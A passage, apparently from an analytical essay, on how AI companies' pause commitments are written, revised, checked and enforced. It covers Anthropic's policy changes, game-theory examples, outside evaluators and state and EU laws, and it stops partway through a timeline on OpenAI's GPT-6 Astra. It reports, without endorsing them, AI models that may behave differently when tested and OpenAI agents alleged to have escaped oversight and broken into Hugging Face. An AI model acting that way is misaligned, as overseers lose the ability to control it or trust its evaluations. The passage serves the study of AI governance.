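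Later events give this argument some support. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, which is close to one of the two thresholds that worried Karnofsky. Anthropic may have found this easier to announce because doing so no longer led directly to a pause. But METR's assessment was already public, and companies have legal reasons to be frank in a prospectus, so Anthropic might have made the same announcement under the old policy.

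Even if the temptation was real, Anthropic could have let someone else decide whether it had reached the threshold instead of removing the penalty. The forum user aysja replied to Karnofsky that the pressure he described should cast doubt on Anthropic's ability to govern itself, and that Anthropic had responded by committing to even less. Karnofsky answered that he had meant psychological pressure, like anyone's reluctance to admit a mistake, and not pressure from executives. This is a fair clarification, but psychological pressure is also a good reason to give the decision to someone who doesn't feel it.

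### A two-firm example

A simple example shows when promises between competitors can work. Two firms, A and B, each choose whether to pause or continue. The invented numbers show how good each outcome is for a firm, counting both safety and commercial success.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4 each | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A continues** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | 2 each |

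A does better by pausing if it expects B to pause (4 rather than 3), and by continuing if it expects B to continue (2 rather than 0). The same is true for B. Both pausing and both continuing are therefore stable, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its choice alone.

The outcome depends on how much the firms trust each other. If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* to A on average, and continuing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Pausing is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds, so a firm that thinks its rival is only slightly more likely than not to pause does better on average by continuing. Matching promises, in which each firm says it will pause if the other does, can help by making each more confident that the other will pause. Once one firm has paused, the other has no reason to break its promise.

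In this version, an unconditional promise would also work, provided B believed it. If A pauses, B gets 4 by pausing too and only 3 by racing ahead. This is a point in favour of Anthropic's old commitment. But if B doesn't believe the promise, or values the outcomes differently, it may race ahead and leave A with 0.

Now suppose that continuing while the other firm pauses is worth 5 instead of 3. If B pauses, A gets 5 by continuing and 4 by pausing. If B continues, A still gets 2 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Continuing is better whatever B does, and B is in the same position, so both continue and get 2, even though each would get 4 if both paused. In this prisoner's dilemma, matching promises no longer work by themselves, because each firm does better by breaking its promise when the other keeps its own.

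The promises therefore need enforcement. If the penalty for breaking one is greater than 1, cheating on a rival that has paused is worth less than the 4 a firm gets by pausing too. A penalty of 2 reduces the 5 to 3, which returns the firms to the first version, where they still have to trust each other. A law could do more by penalising a firm for continuing in any circumstances. With a penalty of 3, continuing would be worth 2 if the other firm paused and −1 if it did not, so pausing would always be better. The essay *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* comes to a similar conclusion without such a model. It argues that voluntary action by companies is not enough and that, if the risk is large, the realistic approach is regulation and eventually international coordination.

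Karnofsky does not think the prisoner's dilemma describes the AI industry. He says that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. A firm in the prisoner's dilemma would see it the same way, so his objection makes most sense if some companies would not want even a joint pause. Suppose company B values both firms pausing at 1 and both continuing at 2. B would then refuse even an enforceable agreement, and only a government could make it stop. In September 2026, several company heads called for a coordinated slowdown, which suggests that at least some would prefer a joint slowdown to continuing, but calling for one is much easier than slowing down.

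### When every firm waits for the others

Anthropic's second scenario requires it to delay if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have strong safeguards. Suppose five companies are about equally advanced and each makes this promise. If exactly one lacks strong safeguards, it must delay until it has them. But if two or more lack them, no company has to delay, because each has at least one close competitor without them. The promise is useful when a single company has fallen behind on safeguards, but it requires nothing when poor safeguards are common, which is the more dangerous situation.

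In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the scenarios leave out the most likely case, in which Anthropic has no significant lead over a competitor with worse safeguards. He presumes Anthropic would then go ahead if it thought its own safeguards were sufficiently better.

A promise to pause that requires strong evidence about rivals can go unused even if every company is willing to keep it. Suppose four firms would each pause if they had strong evidence that the other three would too. All four are willing, but each has only a 50 percent chance of getting strong evidence about any one rival. If these chances are independent, a given firm has the evidence it needs in one case out of eight. All four have it only if all 12 judgements about rivals succeed, which happens once in 4,096 cases. Otherwise, at least one willing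 firm carries on without breaking its promise.

Sharing evidence would make a joint pause much more likely. If each of the four firms published a report that had a 50 percent chance of convincing all its rivals at once, only four reports would have to succeed, and all four firms would pause in one case out of 16. Firms could also choose a trigger that doesn't require them to judge one another's intentions. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines how developers could coordinate a pause if one of them found sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model. One firm's discovery would be enough to start the process, but the others would still have to respond.

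Karnofsky doesn't claim that Anthropic has solved this problem. He describes its commitments about competitors as signalling intentions, and thinks their benefits and drawbacks are both fairly small. He opposed a stricter rule that would make Anthropic pause whenever it lacked evidence about its rivals, because it could require a very expensive pause that nobody thought was a good idea. But he expects that if Anthropic found a reliable way to prevent catastrophes caused by misaligned models, it would publish its evidence or offer to share it privately. If rivals had made similar promises, doing so could put real pressure on them to catch up.

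### The dispute over the February 2026 revision

Many of Anthropic's critics accept much of this reasoning. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* (2026) that almost nobody thinks Anthropic should keep its old commitments purely because it made them, even if that means a senseless pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and says Anthropic was right to abandon it. These critics object that Anthropic let people believe it was bound, benefited from that belief, and should now be held responsible for breaking its promise.

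The evidence about what Anthropic's staff said is fairly strong. Habryka reports that employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them to the mast, like Ulysses, who was tied up so that he could not give in to the Sirens. He also cites a written exchange from 2023 in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the policy. Hubinger said in 2026 that he had only been defending the clarity of the text, and that whether Anthropic might change it was a separate question.

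Drake Thomas, who also works at Anthropic, agrees that Habryka took Hubinger's words out of context. But in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, he concedes that much of the original policy and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments seem far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He says this "reflected pretty poor judgement" and includes himself in the criticism. This is better evidence than the disputed exchange, because Thomas supports the new policy and had little to gain from the admission.

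Karnofsky defends Anthropic by arguing that it had always said it might revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. One reader of his post replies that expecting to improve a policy with experience is very different from following it only if others do the same. If Anthropic had meant its commitments to depend on other developers, it could have written that in the policy from the start.

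People did rely on the old promise, but nobody has shown how extensively. According to aysja, some people based career decisions on it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, says Anthropic used the promise to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. Karnofsky thinks there is probably some truth in such claims, but was surprised by how few people gave specifics about who had promised what to whom. Thomas says the policy "definitely played some role" in recruitment, though he thinks Anthropic's talk of not advancing the frontier of AI mattered more. He also believed that voluntary commitments would make regulation more likely by showing that they worked.

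Another objection is that Anthropic has misunderstood what a commitment is for. One reply to Karnofsky compares the old promise to nuclear deterrence. Retaliating after an attack may do no good, but the threat to retaliate can prevent the attack if the enemy believes it. Similarly, pausing alone may look unwise when the time comes, but a believable promise to do it might have changed how other companies behaved beforehand. A company cannot have this effect if it will keep its promise only when doing so still looks wise.

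Whether the comparison works depends on how rivals would respond. In the first version of the two-firm example, a firm that is certain its rival will pause does better by pausing too, so a believable promise is valuable. In the second version, a firm with the same certainty can get the 5 by continuing, so the promise hurts the firm that keeps it. Karnofsky's view that some rivals would treat a pause as an opportunity implies the real situation is closer to the second version, or worse. He does not name those rivals, and his critics have not shown that he is wrong about them.

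The two sides also disagree about how the public should react to a revision. Karnofsky wants people to judge the changes on their merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is bad in itself. He worries that companies will otherwise be afraid to admit mistakes. Mowshowitz thinks public anger was supposed to enforce the commitments. The example suggests that he is partly right. If a company faces no consequences for withdrawing a promise it has come to think unwise, its promises show only its current views. Some presumption against loosening is therefore useful, as long as a company with good reasons can overcome it.

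### Escape clauses and revision clauses

Using an escape clause leaves a company's original standard in the policy, so everyone can see that the company has fallen below it, whereas revising the policy puts the company back in full compliance.

METR's original 2023 proposal had a demanding escape clause. In the passage Karnofsky quotes, a developer could continue despite unsafe conditions if it believed that the risk from other companies was unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a milder requirement. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it had to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

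Conditions on an escape clause are of little use if the revision clause lets the company easily change the policy. If the company has to choose between announcing that its work is unsafe and asking its board to amend the policy, it will probably choose the amendment.

Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy and invoking its escape clause later if necessary. He decided against this because he thought the announcement would cause little alarm and would teach other developers that they could scrap their commitments as soon as these became inconvenient. He preferred to make a principled revision in advance. Other developers may draw the same lesson from the revision, since Anthropic still withdrew the commitment before it had to act on it.

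Karnofsky also rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise its policy at any time. He began pushing for the new version in February 2025, and it took a year of considerable effort. Thomas says staff could follow early discussion of it from January 2025 and could read drafts close to the final text for at least three months before it appeared. This process slowed the change, but almost all of it happened inside the company. Anthropic announced version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and put it into effect the same day. For about a year, the public had been reading a commitment that people inside Anthropic were working to replace. The year-long process also doesn't guarantee that later changes will be slow, and Anthropic issued four more versions, mostly with smaller changes, by July.

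A notice period would give outsiders time to object and set a minimum length for a pause. Suppose a firm's tests require it to pause on 1 March, and its safeguards will take six months to put in place. If it can revise its policy overnight, it may have to pause for only a day. If it must give 90 days' notice before loosening the policy, it has to pause until at least 30 May. The firm could avoid this by giving notice before the tests, but people would then know that it expected to have trouble keeping its promise. Ninety days would cover one or two releases at the pace Mowshowitz mentions, which is about one new model every two months.

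A delay tied to particular models would be harder to avoid. The firm could promise that its old rules would still apply to every model whose training began before the revision. It could still change the rules for later models, but not in order to release a dangerous model it already had.

Requiring outside approval can prevent a change to a policy, while requiring notice or a delay only affects its timing. Anthropic's first policy required its board to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about changes, but not to get its consent. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request external reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers, but not to block revisions of the policy. An approver from outside the company would be more independent but might be hard to find. Discussing reviewers for risk reports, Karnofsky says that many of Anthropic's employees have friends in the AI safety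 community and could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the reviewing.

Whatever form the restriction takes, it must also apply to changes in the revision clause itself. Otherwise the company could delete the notice period and then loosen its safeguards without notice. The restriction should apply only to loosening, so that the company can introduce a new safeguard immediately.

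Karnofsky would probably object that it isn't always clear which changes loosen a policy. He thinks, for example, that Anthropic's focus on preventing theft of its models may have led it to neglect more ordinary security, so relaxing one requirement might reduce the overall risk. That is possible, but a company could still treat the removal of any requirement as loosening and wait the 90 days. That would have been a short delay for a revision that took a year to prepare. If a requirement became harmful in an emergency, a well-written escape clause could let the company set it aside sooner while still requiring an explanation.

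### Whether an honest weak promise is better

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but became more positive after studying it. They thought Anthropic had three options if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. It could pause as promised and fall behind. It could use the commitment's escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and offer other measures. They prefer the third option, partly because Anthropic's new risk reports cover models it uses internally and explain its decisions to proceed, which no other leading company does in a structured way.

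Despite their approval, they think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks, and they doubt that a report admitting such risks would attract as much attention as a pause. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitment without the added transparency. They also argue that if Anthropic really believes in the collective-action problem, it should be doing more to promote regulation. In their view, whether the revision is good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

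Williams and Freund conclude that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice. This is clearly right for anyone trying to predict what the company will do. A government, for example, may see less need for a law if it expects companies to stop by themselves. Karnofsky similarly says that regulators would be correct to conclude from the revision that "we can't leave this up to the companies."

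The claim is less certain if the aim is to get dangerous projects paused. Suppose a strong promise applies ten times as often as a weak one, the pauses are equally long, and the company always keeps the weak promise. The strong promise still leads to more pauses if the company keeps it more than one time in ten. Karnofsky believes companies would almost never keep it, since he does not expect any leading AI company to slow down significantly by itself because of such a policy. Williams and Freund thought an actual pause unlikely, but "unlikely" could easily mean more than one time in ten.

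A weak promise is also honest only if people can tell that it is weak. After the revision, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company was "committed to doing as well or better" if all its competitors were transparently doing the right thing. Mowshowitz preferred "intending" to "committed", because Anthropic had just shown that it would withdraw a commitment when it changed its mind. If readers still hear a firm promise, the revision has lost much of the advantage of being honest.

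Companies can also make promises that are firm but small enough to keep. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed, whatever its rivals did, to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, or to getting the board's approval before releasing models above a certain level of capability. Similarly, a company that would lose too much by stopping indefinitely while its rivals continue might still promise to stop for six weeks whenever a model reaches a threshold before its safeguards are ready. Anthropic could probably keep such a promise, since in November 2026 it chose to delay training its next model for at least that long.

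## Who decides that a condition is met, and who can check or enforce it

Anthropic will also decide when that delay ends. Amodei said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Under almost every framework, the company that would have to pause also runs the tests, interprets the results and chooses how much to publish.

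### From a test result to a decision

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the company's own specialists assess its models and draft the risk report, and other staff look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what should happen to any development or release plans that depend on it. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards.

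If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This is a meaningful restraint, because Anthropic must persuade both bodies before it can justify a dangerous model by pointing to its rivals' models. But the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the role was major. If the two executives conclude that a model's absolute risk is low, they don't need this approval, even if the board would have disagreed.

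The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy where its meaning is unclear and, together with the chief executive, proposes changes to it, which need the board's approval. The officer who has to say whether a model is "highly capable" can therefore also decide what that definition means and help to change it.

The table compares this with the procedures at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The descriptions of those two companies' procedures date from late 2025 and come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety.

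| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the model | Internal specialists | Internal teams, with review by the Safety Advisory Group | The company itself |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, which may reject the group's advice | "Appropriate" governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council |
| Who can stop the decision | Board and trust, whose approval is necessary in marginal-risk cases | The board's Safety and Security Committee, which may reverse any decision | No separate body named |
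| What outsiders learn | Risk reports every three to six months, with redactions | Summaries of tests and reasons for release, for models at High or above | Government authorities may receive information when a model reaches a critical capability level |

OpenAI's committee has wider power than Anthropic's trust because it isn't limited to marginal-risk cases. However, it has to act to stop a model, since the leadership's decision stands otherwise. In a marginal-risk case, Anthropic needs approval from its board and trust, so it can't proceed if either does nothing.

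Google DeepMind's version 2.0 listed three internal councils joined by "and/or", so an outsider could not tell which of them had to agree. Meta leaves the decision to a leadership team it doesn't identify, and xAI names no oversight body. The Institute also found no written requirement for OpenAI to notify anyone outside the company if a model exceeded its limits.

### Why honest self-assessment is still weak

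Even with full access to the evidence, experts may disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. When METR studied Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together. An honest executive could have concluded either that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for automated research or that it had not, and one of those conclusions could be much more expensive for the company.

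Tests can also miss the danger altogether. Outside testers have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. For example, testing the model won't reveal whether the company monitors every place where staff use it. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

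Because a pause is expensive, a company may check positive results more carefully than negative ones and so miss more dangerous abilities, even if nobody is dishonest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test detects a dangerous ability in 80 percent of the models that have it. The company repeats the test after every positive result and pauses only if the second result is also positive, but it accepts negative results without repeating them. If the errors are independent, the company detects the ability in only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of such models.

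If a company repeats a test only after a positive result, and pauses only if both results are positive, it cuts false alarms from 10 percent to 1 percent but becomes less likely to detect a dangerous ability. No one has to act improperly for this to happen, since checking a costly result twice seems reasonable. If the company instead repeated the test after negative results, and paused if either result was positive, it would detect the ability 96 percent of the time and raise a false alarm 19 percent of the time. A company that has to pay for the pauses will tend to prefer the first procedure, while the people at risk from the model might well prefer the second. Fixing the procedure before anyone sees a result would help, as would letting someone other than the company choose it.

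### Checks by Anthropic's staff

Anthropic promises to share complete risk reports with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, it had to share them with all staff who had regular clearance. Those staff now receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic made the change because some information is important to the assessment but too sensitive to circulate widely. Readers of the complete reports could still notice if the public version left out something important, although they all work for Anthropic.

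Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer receives these reports. If a report is about that officer, a board member must receive it. The board gets quarterly updates on the reports, including any that Anthropic could not substantiate. Anthropic also promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

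These channels work best for clear breaches, such as a missing report. They are less useful to an employee who thinks the chief executive should have found that a threshold had been crossed, because the policy leaves that judgement to the chief executive, and a poor judgement is not necessarily a breach. The yearly review that Anthropic commissions from a third party has the same limit, since it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that the right people had signed a report without asking whether their conclusion was right.

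Other companies offer less in their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI lets employees see summaries of the Safety Advisory Group's test results and recommendations, and has a policy for raising concerns. It found no mention of internal reporting or protection from retaliation in the frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta.

### When Anthropic needs an outside review

Anthropic must obtain an external review of a risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right. The trust can request a review at any other time.

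A report on a model that could help with biological weapons but not automate research would therefore not automatically need a review. In its plan for automated research, Anthropic mentions external review without the condition about redactions. But according to a footnote, the plan only summarises commitments made elsewhere in the policy, so the narrower rule seems to apply.

It isn't clear whether the requirement is now in force. The rule refers to individual models that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold, and Anthropic did not name one in its November announcement.

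When a review does take place, its terms are fairly strong. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, sees a nearly complete report, and publishes any disagreements, including those about the redactions. But the reviewer can't block a decision. Anthropic sends the reviewer the report within a week of sending it to the board and trust, after the two executives have approved it, and asks for comments within 30 days. A critical review could appear after the company has gone ahead.

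Anthropic has obtained more reviews than the rule demanded. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers one section of the February 2026 report, METR read a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the report's public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Voluntary reviews are informative, but Anthropic could stop commissioning them without breaking its policy, unless the trust objected.

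### The embedded evaluators promised in September 2026

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, as the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Both companies have since started to give evaluators this access, on rather different terms.

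Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to see the confidential material and share their conclusions. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, six METR employees have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

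Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

For its first results, METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, whether or not Anthropic agreed. But Anthropic heavily redacted the supporting evidence, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That may be a good reason, since publishing research methods could speed up the race between developers, but other experts still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

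On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. METR will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests have missed, and has some freedom to choose what to investigate.

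Apollo's access is narrower than an employee's. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that it covers only models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI also selects the staff Apollo may talk to. It may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, though it has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI can also limit which supporting evidence Apollo publishes. Apollo kept the right to explain these restrictions publicly, which at least lets readers judge how much weight to give its conclusions.

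In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Apollo's terms support this criticism. But OpenAI describes the programme as a first phase, so it may still fulfil the pledge later.

Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses its safety tests to decide whether a model is ready for release. This may be the part of the programme most relevant to pause commitments, because an outsider could then check how test results lead to decisions, a step most evaluations leave out.

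Neither company's published terms give an evaluator the power to declare a threshold crossed or to order a pause, and the companies choose their own evaluators. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that such audits would remain "company-controlled" until the companies had made their measures firm and public. Amodei proposed in November that legislation cover auditing and embedded evaluators. Such a law could stop a company from ending the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient.

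### When a voluntary text becomes enforceable

A law can order a company to pause in certain circumstances, or it can order the company to follow whatever it has written about pausing. The second kind of law imposes few obligations if the company has written very little.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. The law sets no level of danger at which a company must stop, so the state can enforce a pause only if the company's framework commits to one, for example by saying "we will pause training" rather than "we may pause". This makes firm promises more reliable, but it also gives companies a reason to make fewer of them. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new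 text and its reasons within 30 days.

A company can also keep its voluntary policy separate from the document it writes for the law. Anthropic says it will use separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its policy or differ from it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a similar role. If a pause commitment appears only in the voluntary policy, breaking it would probably not breach the duty to comply with the legal framework. Whether a pause commitment is "legally binding under SB 53" may therefore depend on which document contains it.

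The two documents may also cover different dangers. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. SB 53 also uses it for much smaller disasters, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The legal document must therefore cover more kinds of harm, but SB 53 doesn't require a company to include its pause commitment in that document.

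SB 53 can still apply to a voluntary policy kept in a separate document, because it also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company could break this rule by claiming to follow a voluntary pause commitment while secretly ignoring it, but probably not by openly withdrawing the commitment.

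The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 was close to a legal pause condition, at least for release, because it would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after agreeing amendments with legislators. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, instead follows California's approach of making developers publish a framework and comply with it.

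The same distinction applies to Illinois's SB 315. A provision that forbids training or release above some level of risk would be a legal pause condition. If the text only requires a company to publish a framework, follow it or have it audited, any obligation to pause would still depend on what the company had promised.

The European Union's code of practice comes closer to requiring a pause, because its signatories may proceed only if they find the risks acceptable. As the Future of Life Institute summarises it, they must also assign oversight of risk management to a committee or independent body, record the reasons for important decisions, and keep those records for at least ten years for the EU's AI Office. If they change their framework, they have to explain how and why.

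Signing the code is voluntary, but it is a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. A company that ignored its own finding of unacceptable risk would therefore be in a difficult legal position. The Act also lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, and fine it if it refuses. Of the legal powers described here, this comes closest to letting an outsider make a company stop, although it concerns the sale of a model in Europe more than its training elsewhere. In ordinary cases, the company is still the first to judge what is acceptable.

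### Broken promises as deception

Consumer-protection law does not require companies to make pause commitments, but it may penalise companies that mislead people about their safety practices. California is testing the reach of that law in a suit it filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, over an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

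OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state was singling the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The allegations are unproven, and the case may not settle the status of pause commitments. It concerns statements about what OpenAI was already doing, which a court can compare with the facts. A promise to pause is about the future, and a company might have made it sincerely before changing its mind. The case for deception would be stronger if the company kept advertising the promise after deciding to break it.

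The state also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, a claim based on the danger itself rather than on any promise. It wants a court order requiring the company to develop and test its models safely, as Reuters reported in Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. If the state won, a judge could impose conditions on training that OpenAI never accepted in its framework.

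### The Joint Commitment of 29 September 2026

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic and OpenAI call the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is a voluntary agreement signed by President Trump and leaders of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* sets out its four points. Each company will:

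- put in place robust internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways;
- empower an internal team to ensure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work as intended;
- designate an independent committee of its board to receive reports from these teams and evaluators and ensure that the company fixes the problems they find.

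The agreement has no pause condition. The companies promise to fix problems, which might sometimes involve stopping, but the four points set no deadline and don't require them to suspend work in the meantime. The auditor's task is also limited. If a company's monitoring correctly revealed that a new model can help novices make biological weapons, the auditor could report that the monitoring works perfectly, and the four points would not determine whether the company may continue training.

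Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and it has no legal force of its own. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that it may still be enforceable because it is public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against deceptive business practices, could take action against a company that breaks its public promises.

This argument is strongest for the parts of the agreement that an outsider can check. A company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor would be easy to catch. The argument is weaker for the promise of "robust" controls, since the Institute itself asks which agency or document would determine whether controls are robust. The Institute also asks whether a favourable audit would protect a company from legal action, and what would happen to a new developer that had not signed. It thinks courts might eventually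 treat the agreement as an industry standard, but that this would take time.

Publicity could give the agreement some practical effect, especially if the audits produce detailed public reports, but it can only help to enforce what the companies have promised. Even if the FTC made every signatory comply with all four points, none would have to pause when a model crossed a threshold before its safeguards were ready.

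## What developers did when their conditions came into play

Since outsiders can rarely force a developer to pause, the best evidence about these commitments is what companies have done under them. Only a pause that a written condition required shows that the condition works. If the condition didn't require the pause, the company used its own discretion and could decide differently next time.

### Anthropic's missed requirements in 2024

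After a year under its first policy, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and published four shortfalls in October 2024:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work by itself. On one reading, it should have changed the policy first.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
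- In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. That is easy to accept for the late tests, since the company used the extra three days to improve them. The missing techniques matter more, because without them a model can perform below its real ability and appear to be below a threshold it has already crossed. In an invented example, a model solves a hard problem 30 percent of the time in a single attempt, and a score of 50 percent would trigger stronger safeguards. If the model can make five independent attempts and keep the best, it succeeds 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), so the company would have to strengthen its safeguards only if it tested the model this way.

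Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, and it began to track such gaps. It also changed the rules, for instance by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. It had good reasons for the changes, but they resolved part of the problem by relaxing the requirement. The four shortfalls are better evidence of Anthropic's candour than of its willingness to pause, because none of them called for a pause by itself.

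### The safeguards that Anthropic turned on in May 2025

The clearest case of a written condition changing what a company did came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its level 3 protections. It did so because it could not show, as its policy then required, that a model was far enough from the weapons threshold.

It had also started work well before it needed them. In October 2024 Anthropic published its plans for level 3 and said that its teams were already building the safeguards against misuse. These had four layers:

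- controls on who could use the model and for what;
- classifiers that would screen requests and answers as they appeared;
- slower monitoring, in which a cheap model would scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model;
- a rapid response to new jailbreaks.

The security plan included requiring several people to authorise access to the model's weights and planting fake weights to expose intruders. Anthropic presented all of this as preparation for thresholds in its policy. The case therefore supports a claim of success, because a model was near the threshold, safeguards were in place when the company needed them, and there are signs that the promise prompted the work.

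On 14 May 2025, the same month it reported meeting its level 3 security standard, Anthropic revised the standard so that it no longer required protection against any sophisticated insiders. Previously, it had excluded only those working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. The change made no practical difference if Anthropic's security could already stop such people, but otherwise Anthropic met the standard partly by lowering it. Because Anthropic said its safeguards were ready, the case doesn't show whether it would have held a model back without them.

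Another condition nearly applied in February 2026. Anthropic's policy required it to write an "affirmative case" if a model crossed the threshold for automating entry-level research. In it, Anthropic would have had to identify the most immediate risks from a model with goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said the assessments involved were "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

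This was a sensible way to deal with an uncertain threshold, since Anthropic did much of the extra work without having to settle whether the policy required it. Writing a report as a precaution is also much easier for a company than stopping training, and Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later.

### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its Critical level, the only level at which its framework requires a halt. That makes it the best public test so far of a firmly worded pause commitment. The main events took place in the summer of 2026.

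| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during a test. Afterwards OpenAI restricts some research work and pauses some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity |
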